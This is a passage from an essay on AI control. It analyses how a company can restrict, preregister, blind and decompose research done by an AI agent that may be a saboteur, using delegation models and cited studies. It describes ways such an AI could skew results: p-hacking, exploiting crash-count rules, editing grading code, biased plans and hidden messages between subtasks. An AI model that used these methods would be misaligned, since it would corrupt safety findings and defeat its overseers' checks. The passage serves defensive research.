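A ceiling is the best rule here only because every value of θ is equally likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right action is 0.4 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and the agent always wants 0.1 more. The best ceiling, 0.9, gives the right action in the high case but lets the agent choose 0.5 in the low case, for an expected loss of 0.005. Allowing only 0.4 and 0.9 removes the loss. In the low case the agent wants 0.5 but chooses 0.4, because it is closer than 0.9. Widely spaced options can therefore lead a mildly biased agent to choose correctly, because it can no longer pick an action slightly above the right one.

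A company may have no idea how often each case will arise. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the rule that does best in the worst case. If the principal has to commit to one set of permitted actions, full discretion is optimal when b is at most 1/2, and a fixed action is optimal when b is larger. The principal can improve on both by drawing the permitted set at random. For example, when b = 1/2, the worst expected loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16 if the principal fixes the action at 1/4 with probability one third and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1.

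The best random rule always allows the same default action, always forbids a range of actions just above it, and sometimes allows actions above that range. For b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41, actions between 0.41 and 0.59 are always forbidden, and the worst expected loss is about 0.17. Because of this gap, the agent leaves the default only when the case for a much higher action is strong. He and colleagues also prove that a principal who knows only the largest possible bias should use the rule for that bias, though this still assumes that the principal knows the direction of the bias.

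A company can set a default and a hurdle for departing from it without choosing research rules by lottery, which would be awkward. In the truthful-reporting study, the company could drop crashed runs by default and forbid exceptions for single runs. If the AI thinks the default is wrong, it can ask to rerun all the crashed runs from both copies of the model.

### Adapting the example to sabotage

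A biased agent still prefers a higher action when a higher action is right. A saboteur may prefer a lower one in that case, so a well-spaced menu would not lead it to the right option. The illustration below, which is not from the literature, adapts the standard case to an AI that is either honest or a saboteur.

The right action θ is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company lets the AI choose any action within w of 1/2. With w = 0 the AI has no discretion, and with w = 1/2 it can choose anything from 0 to 1.

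An honest AI chooses the permitted action closest to θ, so it causes a loss only when θ lies outside the permitted range. Its expected loss is (2/3)(1/2 − w)³. A saboteur chooses the permitted action furthest from θ. Its action misses θ by w plus the distance between θ and 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1/12 + w/2 + w².

If p is the chance that the AI is a saboteur, the company wants the w that minimises

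(1 − p) × (2/3)(1/2 − w)³ + p × (1/12 + w/2 + w²).

For p below 1/2, the minimum is where a little more room helps an honest AI as much as it helps a saboteur, with each effect weighted by the probability of that kind of AI: 2(1 − p)(1/2 − w)² = p(1/2 + 2w).

| Chance of sabotage | Best w | Permitted actions | Expected loss at best w | Expected loss with w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
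| 10% | 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.073 | 0.175 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.292 or more |

The first restrictions barely hinder an honest AI. Reducing w from 0.5 to 0.42 cuts a saboteur's expected damage by about a fifth, from 0.58 to 0.47, while an honest AI loses only 0.0003. An honest AI seldom needs the most extreme actions, and when it does, the nearest permitted action is almost as good. It loses more with each further cut. A company should therefore begin by removing the extreme options, even if it thinks sabotage is unlikely.

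Nobody can measure p well, but in this example guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. If the company sets w for a 10 percent chance of sabotage and the true chance is 1 percent, its expected loss rises by 0.007. If it sets w for a 1 percent chance and the true chance is 10 percent, its expected loss rises by 0.011.

The 50 percent cut-off assumes that all losses count equally. At w = 0, a small step towards θ gains as much as a small step away from it loses, so some discretion is worthwhile whenever honesty is more likely than sabotage. If the company gives losses from sabotage ten times the weight, because a saboteur's errors lead to worse decisions later, the cut-off falls to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

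*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) finds the same 50 percent threshold in a model where an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile advises on which patients to treat. The designer controls what the AI can influence by choosing which facts about the patients to reveal to it. Treating a patient who needs it gains one unit, and treating one who does not loses one. If, in every known group, either fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients need treatment, the designer should reveal nothing once the weight placed on the AI being hostile exceeds one half. Below one half, the designer should reveal enough for an aligned AI to identify exactly the patients who need treatment. The switch is abrupt because gains and losses rise at the same constant rate, whereas squared losses penalize extreme actions especially heavily.

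Their designer can also reduce the damage by limiting the share of cases the AI can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI learns only a fact that singles out 1 percent of all patients, it can cause needless treatment of at most that 1 percent. A company could do the same in the truthful-reporting study by writing rules that settle all but the hardest 5 percent of summaries. The AI could then change the share of misleading summaries for either copy by at most 5 percentage points.

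Checking the AI's report against known totals is a weaker safeguard. In an example from Fudenberg and Liang, 40 percent of patients need treatment, and a known fact about each patient separates them from the 60 percent who don't. A hostile AI reports instead that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report matches the known total, and the designer treats the larger group instead of the smaller one.

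### What the example leaves out

The illustration covers only one choice, but diffuse sabotage works through many. Suppose that fifty choices feed into one figure, that their errors add up, and that the loss is the square of the total error. An honest AI's errors fall in both directions and partly cancel, so its expected loss is 50 × (2/3)(1/2 − w)³. A saboteur that always chooses the highest permitted action makes errors that accumulate, so its expected loss is 50/12 + 2,500w². With a 1 percent chance of sabotage, the best w for each choice is 0.19, compared with 0.43 for a single choice and the same kind of saboteur. A company that set each limit separately would therefore give the AI far too much room.

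The best limit on one choice can also depend on the others. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that wants too much of two things at once. It can then be best to fix the sum of the two actions and let the agent choose the difference. In the truthful-reporting study, an AI that wanted the training method to look good would instead judge the trained copy leniently and the other copy harshly. The corresponding rule is to let the AI decide how strict to be overall but require it to apply the same standard to both copies. One way to do this is to hide from the AI which copy wrote each summary.

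The example assumes that the honest AI knows θ exactly. A real one makes mistakes, so its discretion is less useful than the example suggests, which favours tighter limits. If its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of about 0.29, full discretion is no better than fixing the action at 1/2. The example also assumes that the saboteur does not care about detection. A real saboteur might avoid the worst options because they look suspicious, so the company could allow more discretion wherever it checks the work well.

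Effort is also missing, although poor effort was the problem OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra. An AI may have to work to find out the right action, and tight limits give it less reason to do so. Ball and Gao (2024) show that removing moderate options can encourage an agent to gather information, because it can no longer choose a safe middle option instead of investigating. A company might, for example, make the AI call each borderline summary either truthful or misleading, with no option to count it as half. This would do little against an AI that was deliberately withholding effort.

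### Restrict other activities when the work is hard to grade

An AI's choices include what it does besides its assigned task, such as editing shared files, changing the grading code or starting side projects. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains when an employer should forbid an employee's side activities, even useful ones.

In their model, a worker divides time between the employer's task and personal business. The employer pays a commission on measured performance and can forbid a personal activity but cannot limit the time spent on it. For example, a ban on personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the working day. The worker spends time on each permitted activity until another minute of it is worth no more than the commission that minute would earn, and all of this time comes out of the employer's task. The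 employer should therefore permit an activity only if its total benefit exceeds the value of the work it displaces.

If performance is hard to measure, a large commission makes the worker's pay depend heavily on luck, so the employer offers a smaller one. The worker is then tempted to spend too long on personal activities, and the employer should forbid more of them. This is why a salesperson on commission can have more freedom during the day than an official on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. An activity's value is a poor guide to whether to permit it, because the employer may have to forbid the more valuable of two activities if it draws too much attention away from the main task.

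Training rewards are only roughly like a commission, and a saboteur may not care about them. But the reason for using restrictions still applies to AI, since a company that cannot tell good research from bad cannot rely on rewards to direct the AI's effort. The company therefore has more reason to give an AI broad access when the task is to make a program pass a reliable set of tests than when the task is to judge whether a safety method works. Many companies may be tempted to do the reverse, because open-ended research seems to need more freedom.

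### A research deployment with restricted outputs

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how an AI company might restrict a whole research deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their system learns through debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer and receive rewards according to a judge's verdict. Most of the argument concerns this training, but it also needs a deployment in which a few errors cannot cause a disaster. The deployment has these parts:

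- **Limited questions.** The company asks only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and none that turn on value judgements. A typical question would take a person 5 to 15 days.
- **An adviser that cannot run code.** One copy of the model helps staff to plan and prioritise research. The company logs and monitors these conversations, partly to catch attempts at manipulation.
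- **An offline research agent.** Another copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The company also has a version of the model debate the finished paper several times and uses the paper only if it passes every time. Training continues during deployment, with further debates about the agent's individual actions.

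Buhl and colleagues extend Christiano's bound to allow for an error rate, ε′, that training does not remove. The permitted shortfall becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so the loss per decision no longer shrinks to zero. The safety case has to show that these errors are too few to do serious harm. It assumes that successfully sabotaging a study requires at least Z bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run. If 1 percent of the actions in a 2,000-action run were bad, the agent would take about 20 bad actions, so Z would have to be well above 20.

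These restrictions make some kinds of harm much harder. An agent with no outside connection cannot easily copy itself elsewhere, and an adviser that cannot run code can do harm only through what it tells people. The reset also stops the agent from leaving notes or altered files for its next run.

The design does much less to limit choices within a study. The agent may use the data centre however it likes for 12 hours, so it could make all twelve choices in the truthful-reporting study itself. Z may also be very small. Where a single choice can reverse the result, as in Gao and Xiao's trading experiment, one bad action might be enough, and a low error rate would offer little protection. The argument is more convincing if people first make the choices that can each decide the result alone.

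Buhl and colleagues acknowledge several of the remaining gaps. A paper can mislead using only true statements, and debates about whether it contains false claims might not catch this. They write that debating individual actions helps somewhat, but catching errors that are harmless alone but harmful together may require other methods. An agent might also interfere with the reset, or copies of the same model might push in the same direction without communicating. Small biases could then build up over many papers even if no single paper contained enough bad actions to matter. Buhl and colleagues do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

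### A rule for sorting the choices

A company can apply the following rule to each choice on its list:

1. Assume that the AI will pick the most harmful option still open to it, and use the measured effects to estimate how far this would move the result.
2. If the effect is small, leave the choice free. Add up the effects of all the choices left open, as if the AI pushed every one in the same direction, and make sure that the total could not change the decision.
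3. If the effect is large, consider whether the AI will learn something during the work that people could not know beforehand. If not, fix the choice.
4. If it will, offer a menu with a default and one or two alternatives. Every option has to be acceptable even if a saboteur picks it, and the AI has to show specific evidence before it leaves the default. If nobody can write such a menu, fix the choice or give it to a person.

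The total in step 2 includes whatever room for sabotage the menus leave. If that total is too large, the company has to fix more choices or shorten the menus. Where choices interact, the company should test the worst combinations rather than rely on the sum.

The truthful-reporting study might come out as follows:

| Treatment | Choices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Meaning of "misleading"; comparison copy; judge; unit to count; headline figure; rule for saying the method helped | They define what the company wants to know, and running the study adds little to that |
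| Menu | Coding tasks; crashed runs; very short summaries; borderline summaries; task difficulty | The best option depends on details that the AI sees during the work |
| Free | Runs per task, above a minimum | Extra runs mainly reduce noise, provided that the AI sets the number before it sees any summaries |

In the earlier example, the definition of "misleading" could move the measured benefit by 8 percentage points, and each of the other choices could move it by half a point. Suppose that a menu halves the amount by which a choice can move the result. The five menus then account for 1.25 points and the free choice for another 0.5, so the AI can move the result by at most 1.75 points, compared with 13.5 if every choice were open. If the company would adopt the method only for a gain of at least 5 points, the AI could no longer make a true gain of 3 points pass, but it could still do so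 with a true gain of 4. The company would then have to tighten the menus or treat any result below 6.75 points as inconclusive.

The AI's access has to match this sorting. If the company decides what "misleading" means but lets the AI edit the file that contains the definition, the AI still controls that choice.

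## Fix choices before any result is seen

Even if a company gives each choice to the right party, the choice may come too late. If the company defines "misleading" only after counting the misleading summaries under several definitions, it may pick the definition that makes the training method look good, and an AI advising it could encourage this. Preregistration removes this opportunity by fixing the choices before anyone sees the results.

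### How repeated testing produces false findings

If the training method does nothing, a test at the 5 percent significance level still gives a positive result 5 percent of the time. If an AI can run k independent tests and report whichever it prefers, the chance that at least one is positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

An AI can use the same arithmetic to make a useful method look useless. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that at least one of k independent tests misses it is 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

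| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance that at least one test misses a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 27 | 75% | 99.8% |

A study with three open choices, each with three options, can be run in 27 ways. Analyses of the same data are correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive is usually lower than it would be if the tests were independent. If all 27 tests always agreed, that chance would be only 5 percent.

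An AI that chooses its tests after seeing the data can often find false positives. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Ordinary assignments would probably produce fewer false findings, since this one encouraged the agents to search for an effect. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem, because they had seen the data before deciding which tests to run and count.

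Even a mild preference for low p-values raises the false positive rate. In an example from the same paper, an AI runs one analysis, gets a p-value of p, and reports that analysis with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it reports a different one. If there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the AI reports the first analysis half the time. The chance that p is below 0.05 and the AI reports the analysis is 0.05 − 0.05²/2, or 0.04875. When the AI reports the first analysis, the false positive rate is therefore 0.04875 divided by 0.5, or 9.75 percent, nearly twice the nominal 5 percent.

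### Write, lock and follow the plan

For the truthful-reporting study, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Write a plan that covers every choice on the list and states which result would count against the method.
2. Settle each choice. If the best option depends on something nobody can know yet, write a rule that will select it.
3. Lock the plan and the evaluation code in a place where the AI cannot edit them.
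4. Run the study and record every run that starts, including those that crash.
5. Log every deviation from the plan, with the reason and whether anyone had seen results by then.
6. Report the planned analysis whatever it shows, and label everything else exploratory.

The plan has to leave no room for interpretation. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, call for plans that are specific, precise and exhaustive. A specific plan describes every phase of the study in detail, a precise one allows only one reading, and an exhaustive one rules out anything it does not mention. Some entries for the truthful-reporting study might look like this:

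| Choice | Vague entry | Entry that settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "misleading" | Count dishonest summaries | Count a summary if it makes a false statement about the run or omits a failed test, and for no other reason |
| Crashed runs | Handle crashes appropriately | Drop crashed runs, unless more than 10 percent of either copy's runs crash; in that case, rerun all crashed runs from both copies once |
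| Judge | Use an AI judge | Use one named model version with the attached prompt and settings; if an answer is unreadable, ask once more, then send the summary to a person |
| Rule for saying the method helped | See whether honesty improves | The share of misleading summaries falls by at least 5 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero |

An AI that operates the models may be able to exploit rules like the one for crashed runs. It could push the crash rate above or below 10 percent to trigger the branch of the rule it prefers. Another system or a person should therefore operate the models, or at least count the crashes.

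*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives an example of locking. Before evaluating an autonomous research system, the researchers recorded a SHA-256 hash of every file in it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any edit to the file almost certainly changes the hash. They also fixed the models, settings and time limits, and committed to reporting every run once they had sent its start message, so no one could drop or repeat a run after seeing its result.

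A hash reveals a change but does not prevent one, so the company also has to keep the hashes and the evaluation code on a system that the AI cannot write to. The AI can then submit its work for scoring but cannot alter the scoring.

The same researchers also show how to handle deviations from a plan. They had planned to count five runs and exclude a pilot run. After seeing the results of three runs, they amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run. They had also seen one of two sets of AI reviews before they decided which set to treat as the main result. They disclosed both decisions and when they made them, so a reader can judge how much to trust the results. A company should be stricter with an AI researcher. Someone who has not seen the results should approve each deviation, and the report should give the result with and without it.

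### Who writes the plan

An AI that drafts the plan keeps much of its discretion but uses it earlier. It may not need to see the data to steer the result, since the program trained by Miao and colleagues could often predict from the choices alone whether a result would be positive. Each choice in the plan could be defensible even if most of them favoured the same answer.

People should therefore write the entries that matter most. As with the list of choices, they can draw on several models, as long as no single model both proposes an option and decides to adopt it. The entries also have to cover the whole analysis, since fixing only the quantity to be estimated left a gap between the opposing agents in Miao and colleagues' study.

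*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. This would expose hypotheses that an AI later changed or abandoned, but it would not help against a plan that was biased from the start.

An AI can also weaken a plan that people wrote if they rely on it to check their assumptions. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) proposes that an analyst do three things before making a causal claim with AI help: match the method to the data, audit the data, and state in advance what result would disconfirm the claim. But Ashton warns that an analyst who asks an AI whether the data suit the method may get a confident yes, because the question suggests which answer the analyst wants, so she also recommends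 adversarial review and mechanical checks. In the truthful-reporting study, a reviewer could ask a second model for the strongest reasons why the two copies are not comparable, instead of asking whether they are.

### Hide which condition is which

The choices the company left on menus depend on details the AI sees during the work. Blinding lets the AI use those details without knowing which option favours the training method. The company hides which copy of the model wrote each summary until the AI has fixed the whole analysis.

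One way to do this is to shuffle the labels at random, so that "copy A" and "copy B" each contain summaries from both copies. The AI can then examine crashes, borderline cases and task difficulty, choose from the menus and finish its code. The company locks the code, restores the true labels and runs the analysis once.

Experimental physicists have long worked in a similar way. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) applies their methods to AI agents that analyse particle-physics data. An agent develops its analysis on a public simulated dataset and hands over the finished pipeline. The evaluators then run it on hidden datasets and compare its results with the known truth and with an expert's analysis.

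The benchmark also draws on injection tests, in which researchers insert a known signal into the data and check whether the analysis finds it. These tests address a weakness of blinding. An AI needs to know which copy is which to exaggerate a benefit, but it can hide one without knowing, by choosing noisy measures or treating doubtful cases in a way that shrinks any difference. The company could add a known number of misleading summaries to one of the shuffled groups and reject any analysis that fails to detect them.

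Blinding works only if the AI cannot guess what the company has hidden. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), researchers removed the treatment from descriptions of 878 comparisons in clinical trials and asked a model to guess it. The model named the exact drug 20.8 percent of the time, against 0.7 percent by chance. The trained copy in the truthful-reporting study might likewise have a recognisable style. The company can test this by asking a separate model to guess which copy wrote each summary. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Rewriting all the summaries in a uniform style might help, but it could also change which admissions and omissions they contain.

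Hiding too much can make the analysis worse. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) replaced the names of genes, diseases and data sources with meaningless codes in 286 decisions about clinical outcomes. A model recovered only 2 of 72 genes, but accuracy on the decisions fell from 78 to 53 percent, about what a model would score by always giving the more common answer. With the names but none of the evidence, accuracy was 84 percent, so the model could evidently do well from the names alone. The researchers caution that the codes also removed useful context. In the truthful-reporting study, the AI can judge a summary without knowing which copy wrote it, so hiding this should do little harm.

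*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) suggests blinding an AI wherever one would blind a person doing the same task. It advises against blinding for reviewing literature or generating hypotheses, which depend on what the model already knows. Blinding also cannot correct biased data. If the AI picks coding tasks that it expects the method to do well on, the data is already biased before there are any labels to hide.

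### Evidence from human research

Human researchers have used preregistration for long enough to compare results with and without it. The largest difference comes from registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compares 152 standard psychology articles with 71 registered reports. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the standard articles but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

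Preregistration is only one possible cause. Journals publish registered reports whatever the results, but they often reject standard articles that find no effect. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Most of these trials reach publication, which reduces the problem of unpublished results. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

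Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, many of these trials could have reported success. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, but it is indirect. Registration coincides exactly with publication date, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes over the same period. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that they cannot draw a causal conclusion.

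Other comparisons found no such difference. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. One possible reason is that sponsors registered trials early when they expected a good result. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found no clear difference in effect sizes or in how often results were significant. However, the preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 participants instead of 537. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could offset a drop in false positives.

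Poor plans and poor compliance may also explain why preregistration made so little difference. Bakker and colleagues scored 106 preregistrations on how well they restricted 29 researcher degrees of freedom. Plans written on a detailed 26-question form did better than those on a form with little guidance, but neither kind removed all the freedom. Two people reading the same plan agreed only 14 percent of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

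*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Twenty-five had deviated, and only one of those disclosed every deviation. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the exclusion rules. Many deviations were minor, such as recruiting 81 children instead of 80, and some probably improved the study. But readers cannot tell whether a change was sensible or just convenient if they do not know about it. The more recent papers covered by *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* did little better, with only 28 percent following their plans or disclosing every change.

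The journal studied by Claesen and colleagues awarded preregistration badges without reviewing the plans. A company has much more control, because it can write the analysis as code, run the code itself and compare the files automatically. The evidence from human researchers is therefore a poor guide to how well an enforced plan would work, and none of these studies involved a researcher deliberately trying to sabotage the work. They do show that a plan achieves little if nobody checks that it is complete and that researchers followed it.

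### When experiments cost almost nothing to repeat

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. An AI researcher that studies other AI models may be able to run an experiment ten times in secret in an afternoon and then register the version that worked, which a medical researcher cannot do with a trial.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a researcher's choices can change the result of such an experiment. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a realistic answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged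 from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect, depending on the version chosen.

Part of this range probably reflects real differences between models and questions rather than bias. But a researcher who reported only a few selected versions could still falsely suggest that the finding was general.

Vaccaro offers a template for preregistering such experiments. It requires:

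- the exact model versions, settings and limits on computation, with the full text of every prompt;
- the main outcome, statistical test and decision rule, with the prompt and version of any AI judge;
- rules for refusals, unreadable answers and repeated attempts;
- every model and prompt that the researcher will use to check robustness, with a commitment to report all the results;
- a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried;
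- a statement that data collection has not begun.

The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because they remove a natural limit on searching. Cheap experiments do increase the need for a commitment, but they also make it easier to register a plan after secretly testing it. The pilot history is meant to expose this, but Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest researcher can leave trials out. A company should therefore compile the history from its own records of model use instead of asking the AI for it.

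#### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make secret trials less useful. A researcher who uses a language model to label data develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with precise criteria for which future models qualify. The researcher runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model is not available when the procedure is registered, nobody can tune the procedure to it.

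The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The researchers presumed that people had written all of them. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations, with different prompts and settings, on 20 models. They counted a configuration as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

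| Test | Hacked cases | Cases that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| First model released after their own preregistration, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

At least 60 percent of the hacks still failed when the researchers simulated someone picking the most promising configuration. The procedure detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

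The food-diary results are less impressive than they look. Only 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration were hacked, so a combination chosen at random would have failed 76 percent of the time. A judge that guessed would reach the 53 percent threshold in about 31 percent of attempts. Many of these hacks were probably luck, and fresh data might have exposed them just as well as a new model did. In the peer-review task, 12 percent of usable combinations were hacked, but 26 percent of the hacked ones worked again on the next model, which suggests that some real bias carried over.

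A determined AI might also do better than these tests suggest. Thomas and colleagues tried only 11 configurations, but an AI could try thousands of prompts and look for one that biases every current model in the same direction. Such a prompt would be more likely to work on the next model. Thomas and colleagues also note that a researcher could register many plans and report only the one that worked, so a company should allow one registered plan per study.

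In the truthful-reporting study, the company could use a newly released model as the judge. It could not replace the two copies under test, because they are the subject of the study, but it can get a similar benefit from new data. After locking the plan, it can give both copies coding tasks that the AI researcher has never seen and collect new summaries. This is practical because the experiments are easy to repeat.

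### Leave room to learn

Many researchers worry that a fixed plan will stop them from responding to what they find. In *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration*, 54 percent of the psychologists who had never preregistered a study were concerned about losing flexibility. The concern is reasonable because a plan can turn out to be wrong. For example, the company might discover that the judge misreads a common type of log.

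A staged plan deals with problems the company can foresee. It specifies the first stage in full and states in advance how the results will determine the next stage. Vaccaro's example is a test that may be too easy or too hard. If accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90 percent, the researcher switches to harder questions from a list prepared earlier. If accuracy falls below 20 percent, the researcher gives the model more context.

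The company can handle problems that nobody foresaw by separating exploration from confirmation. Suppose it has 2,000 coding tasks. It gives the AI the results from 500 and lets it analyse them in any way. The AI might find that the method seems to help only on long tasks. The company then decides whether to add this hypothesis to the plan, locks the plan, and carries it out on the other 1,500 tasks. The standard error is about 15 percent larger than it would be with all 2,000 tasks, which is often acceptable in exchange for letting the AI explore. If the AI finds something else in the final data, the company labels that finding exploratory and tests it in a new study before acting on it.

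The AI still has some influence during exploration, since it can decide which discoveries to mention. The confirmatory test limits how much the AI can exaggerate an effect, but the test cannot reveal a real effect that the AI chose not to report. For important questions, the company could give the exploratory data to a second AI from another developer.

Sometimes the company cannot hold back data or collect more. Gunsilius and colleagues offer a partial remedy for this case. After the AI has finished, they reset it and run it again on many random subsets of the data. They then check whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the one it reported. The correction is

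corrected p-value = p × λ,

where λ is the chance that the AI picks the analysis on those favourable subsets, divided by its overall chance of picking it. If the AI picks the analysis on 60 percent of favourable subsets and 30 percent overall, λ is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to 5 percent.

The method suits an honest AI that is too eager for significant results. It assumes that the AI writes correct code and describes its analysis truthfully, which a saboteur might not do. It also misses bias that does not depend on the data. An AI that always picks the same slanted analysis has a λ of 1, so the method leaves its p-value unchanged.

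## Split the work into parts that can be checked

Even when a locked plan settles the choices in a study, a single AI that selects the tasks, runs the models, judges the summaries and writes the conclusion can see at every step which way the result is heading. Decomposition gives these jobs to separate workers, which may be copies of one model, different models, ordinary programs or people. The company checks each output before anyone else uses it.

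### Where to cut

A subtask is well chosen if a reviewer can judge its output without knowing the rest of the study. "Analyse the summaries" is a poor subtask because a reviewer would have to redo most of the study to judge the answer. "List every failed test in this run" is better because the reviewer needs only the record of that run.

Before work starts, the company writes down what each worker will receive, what it must return, what it should not learn, and an acceptance test that its output has to pass. The truthful-reporting study might divide into eight subtasks:

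| Subtask | Worker receives | Acceptance test | Worker does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Select coding tasks | A pool of tasks and the locked selection rule | A script applies the rule again and gets the same list | What the training method is for |
| 2. Train the copies | Locked settings and training data | Hashes of the settings and data match the plan | Which tasks the study will use |
| 3. Run both copies | The tasks and two models under neutral names | The number of runs matches the company's own log of model use | Which copy had the training |
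| 4. Classify crashed runs | Error logs with shuffled labels | A second worker classifies a random tenth the same way | Which copy crashed |
| 5. List what happened in each run | The record of the run | The list includes every failure that the test software logged | The summary of the run |
| 6. Judge each summary | The summary, the list from subtask 5 and the definition of "misleading" | The verdicts are right on planted summaries with known answers | Which copy wrote the summary |
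| 7. Calculate the result | The verdicts and the locked code | The code recovers a known effect from simulated data | Which label belongs to the trained copy |
| 8. Write the conclusion | The result and the locked decision rule | A person compares every claim with the result | Nothing, since this worker needs the whole result |

Separating subtasks 5 and 6, which could easily be one job, removes some discretion. A worker that reads the record and the summary together can decide that a failure was too minor to mention just because the summary omits it. If another worker has already listed the failures, the judge has to explain why each omission doesn't count.

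The company also has to check the handoffs between subtasks. Suppose subtask 3 produces 4,000 runs, subtask 4 drops 90 of them, and subtask 5 returns 3,900 lists. Ten runs are missing, although each worker may be able to show that it handled everything it received. The company can have a named person, or a short program it wrote itself, account for every run from start to finish.

Some subtasks can be split further. If each of the two copies runs once on each of 2,000 coding tasks, there are 4,000 summaries to judge. Giving each worker 20 of them turns subtask 6 into 200 separate jobs. Even if all 20 summaries came from the same copy and the worker got every verdict wrong, that copy's share of misleading summaries would change by at most 1 percentage point.

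### From factored cognition to process supervision

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied this way of working under the name factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* describes trying to solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who have little context. In the version Ought presented in May 2018, a person gets a question and perhaps 15 minutes to work on it. The person can answer, take notes or ask sub-questions, which go to other people working under the same conditions. The person passes along a pointer to anything too long to fit in a question, such as a book.

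Each person works briefly and alone and communicates with the others only in writing, so no hidden state can build up over the project. This helps against diffuse sabotage because an AI that starts each subtask with no memory of the others has difficulty following a plan that spans many of them, unless it can hide messages in its outputs.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) applied the same idea to training AI. It proposed iterated amplification, which combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for problems too complicated for people to judge directly.

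Process supervision, a related method, gives a model feedback on each step of its work, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two for training models that judge solutions to mathematics problems. Process supervision did significantly better with every amount of data tested. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives two reasons to expect process supervision to have an advantage: it shows where a mistake is, and it can correct a faulty step that happened to lead to the right answer.

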